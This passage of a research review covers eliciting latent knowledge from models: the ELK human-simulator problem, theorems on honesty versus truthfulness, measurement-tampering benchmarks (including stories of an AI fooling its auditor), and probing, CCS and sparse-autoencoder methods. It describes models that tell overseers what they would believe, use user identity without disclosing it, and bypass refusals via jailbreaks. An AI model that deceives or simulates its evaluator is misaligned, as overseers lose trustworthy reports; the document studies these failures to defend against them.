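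Hints that the user was Black or a child shifted the recommendations in all five models tested, while hints that the user was White had no significant effect in any. When the shift was strong, it was usually larger in conversations where the hints had changed the activations more, with correlations of up to 0.87. The correlation was weak or absent in several other conditions. In three of the models, Yan and colleagues also removed the direction associated with a hint from the activations while the model wrote its answer. This often reduced the shift more than telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased stereotyping. But whether they could remove one attribute's effect without changing another's depended heavily on the model and the attribute.

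These experiments show that models respond to cultural associations, but they don't show that the models would be right about real users, because a language model wrote the conversations from a list of identity cues.

A probe can sometimes decode an attribute that doesn't affect the model's output. *It's How You Ask* (2026) added male or female names to the end of prompts. A probe could tell the name's gender from a small Llama model's activations with up to 71.7% accuracy, but the names had no effect on the answers. Writing style associated with women or men was easy to decode and did affect the answers. An overseer who searched the activations for "the user's gender" could find the name signal and miss the style signal that affects the answers.

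A model may also use information about a person without mentioning it. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues named one of 280 people as the user, then gave Claude models tasks unrelated to the user's identity. When the named user was a well-known AI researcher, the models were slightly less confident that they would act as they had predicted (by 1.4 percentage points on average) and graded answers slightly more harshly. Only summaries of the models' written reasoning were available, and these mentioned recognising the user in only 0.84% of trials.

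The name was in the input here, so the models only had to connect it to what they had learned about the person. The effects also varied a lot between people. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, confidence fell by 5.0 points, and it fell in 22 of 24 models from six families. But in a full repeat with another model, GLM-5.2, she ranked only 45th for overall effect size. The results are good evidence that recognising a user can affect behaviour without appearing in the written reasoning, but they don't show what the models infer about each person.

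### Tracking what a character believes

Research on beliefs mostly uses false-belief stories. In a typical one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, somebody moves the marble to a box, and the model is asked where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, so the model has to keep Sally's belief separate from the marble's actual location.

A correct answer to a false-belief story doesn't show how a model reached it, because such stories are common in training data. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) notes that on stories selected to be difficult, accuracy fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. These are older models, and adults also sometimes fail on altered versions. The paper's own experiments suggest that models solve the standard task with reusable components. One of these detects when a representation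 differs from reality, whether it is a character's false belief, an outdated photograph or a wrong sign.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) builds on earlier work in which a model retrieves information about what a character did and could see, and links the character to an object and its state. Its new finding is that answers about the belief and answers about reality pass through the same internal slot, while a separate component selects which of them goes there. A probe on the slot alone might therefore find "basket" without revealing whether that is where the marble is or where Sally thinks it is.

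*Mechanist* (2026) reports separate attention heads for personal beliefs and for beliefs that a text attributes to somebody. In the small model Pythia-1B, masking the heads for attributed beliefs disrupted performance on those beliefs, and the disruption grew as training went on.

A model can also track one character's belief without a coherent account of the events that led to it. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested Olmo2 13b on stories in which one character moves an object while another is away. The model could answer where the object was and where the absent character would look. But it did poorly when asked where the character who had moved the object would look, or even which character had moved it. Since the two characters' beliefs differ only because one moved the object, the model's success with the absent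 character may come from a shortcut.

In all these stories, a reader can infer each belief from the text with near certainty. Real people's beliefs often leave only traces in what they do and write. Andreas's artificial encyclopedia is a similar case, in which a network learned to tell authors apart by the propositions they included. A closer test with real people would give a piece of information to a random subset of them, record everyone's later choices or writing without mentioning the information, and check whether a model trained on those records represents who had been told.

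## Training a model to report what the overseer cannot check

Even if a predictor tracks a hidden cause, rewarding correct answers may not be enough to train it to report that cause, because the direct translator and the human simulator in the ELK problem earn the same reward wherever the overseer judges correctly.

Suppose the predictor in the clerk's office can read the mailbox where warnings arrive, while the overseer can still read only the log. The overseer trains the predictor to answer "Has the clerk had a warning about this vendor?" and provides labels only where the log makes the answer fairly clear. If rejections outnumber approvals by three, a warning is 99.5% likely, so the overseer uses the label "warned". If approvals outnumber rejections by two, a warning is 0.3% likely, so the overseer uses the label "not warned".

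The direct translator answers from the mailbox, and the human simulator answers from the log, as the overseer would. Their answers nearly always match on these vendors, but they differ on a new vendor with an empty log and a warning in the mailbox. The translator answers "warned", while the simulator answers "not warned" because only 20% of vendors have warnings. The overseer has no label for such a vendor, so the training data leave out the cases that would best separate the two reporters.

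The few disagreements in training favour the simulator. Of the vendors with three more rejections than approvals, 4 in 733 have had no warning, but the overseer labels them "warned" anyway, so the translator loses reward on them and the simulator doesn't. The overseer can't remove the wrong labels because nothing in the log shows which labels are wrong.

### Three remedies and their counterexamples

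Christiano and colleagues assess proposed remedies through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where that method produces a dishonest reporter. One plausible world is enough to reject a method, because they want one that works for any predictor that training might produce. The counterexamples therefore show that a method can fail, but not how often it would.

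One proposal is to get labels from someone who knows more than the overseer. In the vault example, a person could operate the security system, deliberately fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose people could think of 100 vulnerabilities in the camera software, and the operator exploits one. An observer who checks only a few of the others will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates this observer loses reward. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100, would pass every test a human operator could set and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. Similarly, if a colleague labelled the vendors she had warned the clerk about, a reporter could learn to report only her warnings and leave out a competitor's.

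A second proposal is to penalise complexity. The simulator has to contain a model of how a human reasons, while the translator only needs to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. However, the human model has a fixed size, and translation can get more complicated as the predictor grows. If a predictor represented a room as atoms, the translator would need many layers of definitions to count the people in it. For a large enough predictor, simulation could be simpler than translation.

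The third proposal would penalise reporters during training for using results that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes what happens to the diamond before it predicts what the camera will show, so the translator can use that earlier result, while the simulator needs the finished video. In the counterexample, a robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and will steal it only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the human is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the theft will happen. A reporter that predicts the human's belief can therefore finish before an honest one.

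The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, then offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to each main family of proposals. For instance, two situations may look identical on camera although the diamond is safe in only one. Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers differ between such situations, since the simulator's answers would not. But a simulator could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit the video, so its answers would vary without being any more honest.

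### Honesty and truthfulness in a causal diagram

Each counterexample rules out only one proposal, so Friedl and colleagues formalise the problem with causal influence diagrams to prove something about all training methods of a certain type. These diagrams use arrows to connect chance variables, decisions and utilities. A utility is the score that training is meant to maximise. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the decision-maker observes that variable.

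In the diagram for the clerk's office, arrows run from the warning to the mailbox and to the clerk's logged decisions. Arrows run to the model's answer, D, from the mailbox, the log and the question. An arrow runs to the overseer's judgement, E, from the log but not from the mailbox. The reward depends on D and E. The warning is latent for the overseer, so no arrow runs directly from it to the reward.

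An agent here is a rule that gives a policy for every possible change in the environment. It is *robustly capable* if each policy is optimal for the corresponding change. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a weather-reporting system whose wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". If its reward depends on the actual weather, a robustly capable system that learns of the fault stops relying on the gauge and infers the wind from other measurements.

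They then define two properties of an answer to a question about a variable Y:

- An answer is *truthful* if it is the actual value of Y.
- An answer is *honest* if no other value of Y is more probable according to the agent's own model of the world, given what it observes.

A football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is wrong, because he lacks information. Another referee may have perfect linesmen but overrule a correct report because he wrongly believes that somebody has bribed them. His call is also honest and wrong, but the cause is his bad model of the world.

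Their theorem on when the two properties coincide rules out both problems. It assumes that the agent's observations always determine the true value of Y. Then, in almost all environments that meet the theorem's technical conditions, the best guess of a sufficiently capable agent is always true, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. The proof uses Richens and Everitt's theorem that a sufficiently adaptable agent must have a nearly accurate causal model. An accurate model would give the true value a probability of 1, so a nearly accurate one gives it more than one half.

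The theorem can apply to a predictor that reads the mailbox, which determines whether there was a warning, but not to one that reads only the log. With only the log, the honest answer after one rejection is "warned", which is wrong for 31% of such vendors however capable the model is. The answer is the same after two rejections, although the probability of a warning has risen from 69% to 95%. Friedl and colleagues define honesty in terms of single answers because language models mostly assert facts rather than probabilities, but an overseer of the clerk would probably want the probability. Scoring rules that reward accurate probabilities have existed for decades, but they require the true outcome, which this overseer never observes.

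### Why correct feedback is not enough

If the overseer could check every answer, rewarding true answers would also reward honest ones, because an agent's best guess is the answer most likely to be true. Friedl and colleagues prove two negative results about evaluators who can't check everything. They call an agent that gives the evaluator's best guess an *evaluation simulator*. This is the same idea as the human simulator, except that the evaluator need not be human.

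The first result is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, because matching the evaluator earns more reward than honesty. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable judgement differs from the most probable truth. The wrong labels on 4 in 733 vendors are learnable for a predictor with the mailbox, since it can predict the overseer's label from the log and the truth from the mailbox. If the overseer instead mislabelled a random 10% of vendors, the truth would still be the best guess at each label, and honesty would still earn the most reward. One learnable mistake is enough for the theorem because it applies to exactly optimal agents. A real model might stay honest despite a small loss of reward.

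The second result assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some outside it. Friedl and colleagues illustrate it with a model that learns from an engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct.

| Code | Truth | Engineer's judgement | Honest answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: simple and correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
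| Training: obvious bug | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| After training: subtle bug | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

The proof compares two goals, one that rewards the agent for giving the answer most likely to be true and one that rewards it for matching the engineer's answer. On the training code, the same policies are optimal for both goals. Friedl and colleagues call this *goal-environment ambiguity*. An agent that has an accurate model of the world and always pursues the second goal gets full marks in training, so a training method that does not favor one robustly capable agent over another may produce it. When the code contains the subtle bug, this agent reports that the code is correct, although its model implies otherwise.

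This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. More training on the same type of code wouldn't help, because the two agents would give the same answers on all of it.

In terms of identifiability, the agent's goal is the unknown and its answers on the training distribution are the data. These data cannot distinguish the honest agent from the simulator, so the two belong to the same equivalence class. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem was worse in one respect, because even a person's complete behaviour did not determine the person's aims. Here, a single answer about the subtle bug would distinguish the two agents, but the overseer would have to know the truth about the bug to tell which answer is honest.

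### What the impossibility result leaves open

The second theorem shows only that training *may* produce the simulator. It gives no probability for this, and an indifferent method may also produce the honest agent. A method is indifferent if, for all the developers know, either agent could result. A good theory of how neural networks generalise could therefore change whether the theorem applies, even if the training method stayed the same.

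Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and developers use the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. This makes the problem easier than the one Christiano and colleagues describe, in which a predictor's concepts may not match human ones. Without the assumption, honesty would be harder to define and to train. For example, a predictor that merges a colleague's warnings with a competitor's may not represent who sent a warning.

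The theorem's proof doesn't rule out methods that use a model's internals, such as reading a hidden cause directly from activations, because a translator and a simulator may compute the same answers in different ways. An overseer who can recognise the difference has evidence that the answers don't provide, although this doesn't show that any of these methods works.

A preference for simple models can also break the tie if the honest agent is simpler. Some evidence suggests that neural networks have this preference. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which networks learn simple functions earlier than complex ones. It also discusses a 2023 study in which Burns and colleagues trained strong models on the labels of weaker ones. The strong models copied some of the weaker models' mistakes but avoided others, perhaps because the right concept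 was a simpler fit than those mistakes. Harris and colleagues expect a model to learn an error if a simple rule, such as agreeing with the user, predicts much of the feedback.

Extra data can narrow the ambiguity. A developer who plants subtle bugs can label them correctly, and training on those labels would expose a model that simulates an ordinary engineer. The theorem then applies again with the better-informed developer as the evaluator, and the remaining risk is bugs that this developer would miss too. The extra data therefore helps an overseer who cares mostly about moderately subtle bugs, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will report what no person can check.

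### When the predictor already models people

Models that predict people pose a special difficulty for a complexity penalty, because the overseer is also a person. A model trained to predict people may already be able to work out what someone would conclude from given information. A reporter could reuse that ability to simulate the overseer, and would only have to specify whose conclusion to give. This would weaken the argument for the penalty, which relies on a simulator having to build a model of human reasoning from scratch.

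Language models start even closer to simulation. They are first trained to continue text as a person would, and people often write false things. Christiano and colleagues expect that, if the models' inner workings become harder to understand, it will be less and less clear whether their words express their own beliefs or predict what a human would say.

A model can simulate a poorly informed person without losing better information. The chess network Maia-2 kept much the same information about the best move when it predicted a novice's blunder. Such information may still be available to report, but training has to select a reporter that uses it.

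Some entrants for the ELK prize proposed detecting a simulator by testing whether a second model can easily predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations. If it can, the reporter probably contains a model of a human. The Alignment Research Center replies that a simulator could be too scrambled to adapt easily to another task, yet still be simpler than honest translation. The test has a more basic problem when the predictor is itself trained to predict people, because the reporter shares the predictor's computation, so even an honest reporter's activations would help to predict human behaviour.

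One reply is that simulation can still take more computation than translation. Christiano and colleagues point out that the simulator has to go through a human's reasoning for every question, while the translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. A penalty on computation time might therefore favour the honest translator, and its advantage could grow with the predictor. Their counterexample is that the human's reasoning may be easy to reproduce on every training case, so simulation takes a fixed amount of computation while translation takes more as the predictor grows. Adding very hard cases, such as an encrypted message, might not help, because both reporters could fail on them. They are more hopeful here than about their previous counterexamples, because they can't rule out that a clever choice of training cases would give the translator a large enough advantage.

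The reply works well in the clerk's office. A predictor with access to the mailbox forecasts a rejection with probability 0.9 after a warning and 0.1 otherwise, without needing the log. The translator only has to check whether the forecast is above one half. The simulator has to count the decisions in the log and apply the overseer's standards, which is extra work even if the predictor has good machinery for modelling people. So that machinery shortens the simulator's description more than its running time. The translator's advantage would probably be smaller for a hidden cause such as ambition, which might affect thousands of forecasts slightly and have no convenient summary inside the predictor.

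Labelling errors can also cancel the advantage. Suppose training selects the reporter with the smallest total of description length and loss on the labels, both measured in bits, and the log predicts every label exactly. If one label in 200 is wrong, an honest reporter that allows for this error rate has a loss of about 0.045 bits per label, or 450 bits over 10,000 labels. A simulator that reproduces the errors has no loss. To be selected, the honest reporter must have a description more than 450 bits shorter, a difference of about 57 characters of plain text. With a million labels at the same error rate, the difference would have to be more than 45,000 bits. Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the calculation shows why collecting more labels can make the problem worse if the errors are systematic.

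### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four datasets for testing solutions to a closely related problem. Each contains texts with several measurements of an outcome, and sometimes all the measurements are good although the outcome is bad. One dataset represents the vault in short Python programs. A list called the vault holds a diamond object, and code for a protector and a robber changes the list. Three checks then measure the vault's shine, hardness and text description. The robber's code might replace the diamond with a rock of the same hardness, in a vault altered to pass the other two checks.

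Each dataset has a trusted part, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, in which they may not. Methods may train on the texts and measurements from both parts, but not on the true outcomes in the untrusted part. The score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing gives 0.5. A model trained on all the measurements resembles the human simulator, since it learns to predict what they will show. Training only on the trusted part resembles the basic ELK strategy of starting with easy questions.

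Roger and colleagues compared these two baselines with more elaborate methods, most of which train probes on the model's activations. One treats disagreement between measurements as a sign of attempted tampering, an example of using an extra kind of data. The results differed greatly between datasets:

- On the diamond programs, four methods beat the baselines. The paper's main text places them well short of a classifier trained on the true outcomes, although its summary table describes them as close to it.
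- Another dataset has stories about an AI that must reach a profit target and sometimes plans to fool its auditor. A classifier trained on the true outcomes was nearly perfect, but no other method came close.
- The third has texts that a model revises according to a list of conditions, and the task is to tell whether the last condition holds. Looking for evidence of tampering beat the baselines there but remained well below the classifier trained on true outcomes.
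- The last dataset has functions that pass their tests but may still be wrong. The elaborate methods did no better than the baselines, and even the classifier trained on true outcomes did poorly.

The stories are the clearest warning to an overseer that generalising from easy cases can be worse than guessing. The classifier's near-perfect score shows that a model could learn the distinction from those texts. Yet probes trained only on the trusted stories scored clearly below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank fake successes above real ones. The failure on the functions is harder to interpret, because the models may have been unable to distinguish correct functions from incorrect ones.

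The evidence is limited mainly because the models, with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, were far weaker than current ones, and because the tampering was artificial. In the stories, GPT-4's answers were also used in place of both the auditor's findings and the truth.

### From easy questions to hard ones

An overseer who can label only easy questions needs the model's skill to carry over to hard ones. Earlier studies disagree about how well it does. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) suggest that the studies disagree partly because they relied on human judgements of difficulty. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues instead estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty together with each test-taker's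 ability.

They divided each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, then trained seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training carried over less well as the gap in difficulty widened, and when the gap was large, the trained model sometimes did worse than before training. Training on either the easiest or the hardest questions did not give consistent improvements across the whole range.

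Results on planning problems were more encouraging. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 tasks of limited complexity and tested them on harder ones. Every training method except ordinary supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the hard tasks, and a form of reinforcement learning worked best. The models had more trouble applying a procedure to a different representation than to more complex tasks in the same representation. An overseer's questions could involve either type of change. Asking about a subtler bug mostly increases the difficulty, but a question about a colleague's motives may be an unfamiliar kind of task for a model that has only answered questions about code.

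These experiments are only partly relevant to honesty. The researchers had correct answers to the hard questions, and a wrong answer could mean the model lacked the skill. To distinguish an honest model from a simulator, we need questions that the model can answer correctly but the evaluator would get wrong in a predictable way.

Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, usually had little correlation with difficulty for the models. This could help an overseer, because a question that is hard for a person to check may still be as easy for the model as its training questions. The skill would then have to generalize only a little. But the model could still have learned to give the evaluator's answer.

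### Describing the evaluator in the training data

If labels reflect a particular evaluator's limits, one option is to tell the model about those limits. Harris and colleagues add a description of the evaluator to each training example, then after training describe a better evaluator than any described in training. They hope the model will learn how feedback depends on the evaluator's quality and extrapolate to the better one. They tested this in two small experiments.

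In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. When the answer was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so, while agreeing earned a reward equal to the evaluator's suggestibility, which varied from 0.5 to 1.5. When the researchers told the model after training that suggestibility was zero, it accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions of the evaluator's suggestibility and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled descriptions. The benefit was unreliable, since the model learned to use the description in only six of the nine training runs.

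Part of the training already rewarded the behaviour the researchers wanted, because correcting the user earned a higher reward than agreeing whenever suggestibility was below 1. If values were spread evenly over the range, the two responses earned the same reward on average, which could explain why the model without descriptions didn't improve. The descriptions therefore helped the model separate good feedback from bad, but the experiment didn't test whether the model could learn honesty from bad feedback alone.

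The other experiment came closer to that. Harris and colleagues trained a model on political texts with a progressive or conservative slant and described the slant in each prompt. When they later asked the model for an unbiased text, the result was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the training prompts had no such descriptions. The figure for the original model, which had never seen the slanted texts, was 82.0%. The grader was a language model from the same family as the one that wrote the training texts, so some of the gain may reflect a preference for familiar style.

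In both experiments, a competent evaluator could have checked the answers. If nobody can check them, a description of an ideal evaluator is ambiguous, and could lead the model to report either what is true or what a very careful person would conclude from the evidence that people can see. If the clerk's overseer described a perfectly careful reader of the log, a model that simulated this reader would still answer "not warned" for a new vendor with a warning in the mailbox. The overseer could ask for the right answer by describing a reader who has also seen the mailbox, but only after realising that the mailbox matters.

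## Reading a hidden cause from a model's activations

The impossibility theorem for training on behaviour does not cover an overseer who ignores the model's answers and reads the hidden cause from its activations. The usual tool is a probe, which learns from labelled examples, but the overseer has no labels for a hidden cause. An overseer who could label every vendor as "warned" or "not warned" would have little need for the probe. Researchers have tried several methods that work without these labels, and each relies on an assumption instead.

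### Labels from the easy cases

The most direct approach is to train the probe on cases the overseer can check and hope it works on the rest. In the mailbox example, the network's activations may contain both the mailbox's content, which the overseer can't see, and the number of rejections minus approvals. A linear probe could use either one to fit the overseer's labels for vendors with clear logs, but the count fits slightly better because it reproduces the overseer's mistakes.

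A small probe can't work out from scratch what an overseer would conclude, which gives it one advantage over the reporters in the ELK problem. But if the network has already computed something that gives the same answers, the probe can read that instead. Transfer from easy cases failed badly in Roger and colleagues' stories about an AI that fools its auditor.

A few labels could show which explanation is right, if they come from vendors for whom the two explanations predict different results. Suppose the overseer gets permission to open the mailbox for 20 new vendors, chosen at random. Their logs are empty, so a probe that relies on the count would classify them all as "not warned". There is about a 99% chance that at least one of the 20 has a warning, which would expose the mistake. However, the overseer has no such record to check for a belief or an aim that nobody wrote down.

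### What each kind of evidence supports

Even a probe with good labels supports only some conclusions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy to sort claims about the inside of a network into three levels: associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case. Evidence at one level does not in general support a claim at a higher one. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests, except when a "jailbreak" prompt bypasses the refusal. The table applies the same questions to this example and to a warning.

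| Level | Refusal | A hidden warning | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict whether the model refuses? | Do the activations predict whether the clerk had a warning? | Whether the network uses this information |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Does replacing them change the forecast of a rejection? | Whether other mechanisms exist, and whether the effect extends to new kinds of input |
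| Counterfactual | For this successful jailbreak, what change would have made the model refuse? | For this vendor, what change would have lowered the forecast? | Whether the answer holds for any other input |

Refusal is the model's own behaviour, so researchers can see whether it happened and whether an intervention changed it. But when they intervene on activations that seem to represent a warning, they see only the forecast. Suppose adding a direction to the activations raises the forecast probability of a rejection from 0.1 to 0.9. The network's output depends on that direction, but the direction could represent either "the clerk has had a warning" or "the clerk will reject".

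To tell these apart, the overseer needs a case where a warning doesn't lead to a rejection, such as when a manager orders the clerk to approve every invoice from a vendor despite a warning. A direction that represents the warning should still be active for that vendor, while one that represents the coming rejection should not.

At the third level, researchers can answer some counterfactual questions about a single forecast by rerunning the network on the same input with one change, provided they specify what stays fixed. They can't rerun the clerk's own decisions, so similar questions about those decisions remain open.

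Joshi, Mueller and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. About half were worded in a way that could suggest a stronger conclusion than the method supported, often because they used verbs such as "encodes". The researchers attribute this more to the field's unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

### Searching for the logic of truth

If labels are missing, one could instead look for a direction with the logical properties of truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, call their version of this contrast-consistent search (CCS). They write each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the activations for both. They subtract the average of each group, so that the words "Yes" and "No" no longer separate the two. Then they train a linear probe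 to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, by minimising

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from outputting one half every time. Neither term uses a label, and the method does not determine which end of the direction means "true". For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

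Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the prompt included examples with wrong answers, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues also report that a probe fitted on one task transferred to unrelated ones. These results suggested that CCS had found something like the model's knowledge, separate from its output.

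Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the loss is not specific to knowledge. They take any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether the vendor's name starts with a vowel, and set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for questions that have the property, and the reverse for all others. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero. Any such property therefore minimizes the loss as well as the truth does.

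Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to test whether a linear probe would learn an irrelevant property in practice, which the theorem doesn't show. They asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS then did no better than chance on the reviews, and in many runs its probe separated the two words perfectly. Two simpler unsupervised methods also picked up the added words.

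In a more realistic test, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. In a third test, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, still learned her opinion on the texts to which those views applied.

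How prominent a feature is seems to decide the result. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis by Scott Emmons, which found that taking the direction of greatest variation in the same pairs was 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the method's hidden assumption that, once normalisation has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most salient feature is knowledge.

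This is a serious problem for an overseer of a model that predicts people, because people's beliefs are consistent in the same way. If the question is whether an invoice is fraudulent, the clerk's probabilities for "yes" and "no" add up to 1, and so do the overseer's probabilities and the model's best estimates. Adding more rules of logic would help only if some of these candidates broke them. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have the same difficulty separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

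### Features learned first and named afterwards

A sparse autoencoder doesn't look for any particular concept. Its encoder, φ, turns an activation vector a into a long list of features, and its decoder, ψ, turns the features back into an activation. Training minimises

‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total size of the features, so that most are zero for any one input. Afterwards, a person or a language model names each feature by looking at texts that activate it. The overseer hopes that one of the features will represent the hidden cause.

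Without the penalty, this would have the same ambiguity as factor analysis, since we could mix the features in any invertible way and undo the mixing in the decoder. The theorems about softmax outputs don't remove the ambiguity, because they too leave an unknown linear map. The penalty rules out most mixtures, but the features we get still depend on choices such as how many to allow.

Suppose a network adds a unit vector u to its activations if the clerk has had a warning and a perpendicular unit vector v if the vendor is new. An autoencoder with two features can use u and v as their directions. A new vendor with a warning has the activation u + v, so both features have the value 1 and the penalty applies to their sum, 2. A third feature in the direction of u + v can reconstruct the same activation alone with a value of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower.

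Training now favours a separate feature for "new vendor with a warning". The feature for u, which an overseer would probably name "warning", is inactive for those vendors. An overseer who relied on it would miss every warning about a new vendor, even though the autoencoder met its training objective.

Naming the features doesn't solve this, because the name "warning" would fit nearly all the examples that activate u. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues also cite work in which automatic naming scored well even on features of networks with random structure. A good description of when a feature is active is evidence only of an association. Another autoencoder might also divide the same activations differently.

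### Pairs in which few causes change

Comparing two activations can remove some of this ambiguity, because whatever is the same in both cancels out. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, apply a sparse autoencoder to the differences between pairs of activations. Nobody has to know which concepts changed within a pair, or how many. They prove that each learned feature then corresponds to one concept, up to order and scale, under these assumptions:

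- Activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- The directions for the concepts that vary are linearly independent, so there cannot be more of these concepts than the activations have dimensions. The changes must also span all of them.
- For each concept, the pairs in which it stays the same include, between them, changes in every other concept.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously.

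The proof first shows that an autoencoder with perfect reconstruction recovers the concepts up to an invertible linear map, much as in the softmax theorem. It then shows that, under the last two assumptions, mixing the concepts always increases the average number of features that change per pair. Limiting this average to its true value during training therefore rules out any mixing.

The pairs don't have to be close matches. Suppose a clerk's emails reflect mood, workload and suspicion of a vendor. Two of the three could change in every pair, as long as each combination of two sometimes occurs. Each one then stays fixed in the pairs where the other two change.

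The guarantee fails if two causes always change together. If every new suspicion also spoils the clerk's mood, and the mood never changes otherwise, there are no pairs in which one changes and the other stays fixed. The sum and difference of suspicion and mood then generally change in exactly the same pairs as suspicion and mood themselves, so they are equally sparse and the method can't distinguish the two versions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic, where the method won't learn a separate feature for either if the two always shift together in the data.

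The assumption that changes are continuous also matters, and the clerk's warnings violate it because they are either present or absent. Suppose there are two such yes-or-no causes, and only one changes in 40% of pairs while both change in 60%. An average of 1.6 causes then change per pair. If only one cause changes, their sum and difference both change. If both causes change, the difference stays the same when they change in the same direction, and the sum stays the same when they change in opposite directions. The sum and difference therefore average 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 changes per pair, so the sparser answer is the wrong one. A network's estimate of how likely a warning is could vary by degrees, so it might come closer to meeting the assumption than the warning does.

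Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues tested the method on final-layer activations from the small model Gemma-2-2B. They scored each method by the correlation between its features and the concept labels, where 1 is perfect.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Public sparse autoencoder (GemmaScope) | Linear probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
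| True and false answers | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The gain over an ordinary sparse autoencoder was largest on the word pairs, each of which changed at most one of the two concepts. On the realistic data the gain was mostly small, and the probe with labels always did better. A direction for changing English to French, learned from words for occupations, transferred to words for household objects, while directions from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues don't claim their method is better in general. Its main benefit is that an overseer can find out which kind of variation is missing.

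*Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, identifies concepts from differences in the model's behaviour instead of from pairs of texts. In their example, a language model judges from a biography whether someone earns a six-figure salary. The answer is usually yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants it depends on gender. Moving from one group of answers to another therefore sometimes requires changing only the occupation, and sometimes only the gender. The concepts can be identified, up to order and scale, if each is the only difference between at least one pair of groups and they affect the groups' log-probabilities linearly.

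On simulated data with two concepts and a complicated mapping to the observations, the method's features correlated at 0.92 with the true concepts, compared with 0.67 for a plain autoencoder. The drawback for an overseer is that the method finds only concepts that change the output, so in the clerk's office it could find a warning but not who sent it.

### Asking another model to read the activations

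Probes and autoencoders leave the overseer with directions to interpret. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a prompt with a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, they add an activation vector v from the target model to the oracle's own internal state h:

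h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The direction thus comes from the target model and the length from the oracle. The oracles were trained on about a million examples of three kinds: answering questions about the target's instructions, classifying texts, and predicting the words just before or after the activations. In all three, the text provides the right answer. The method assumes that the skill carries over to information that no text states.

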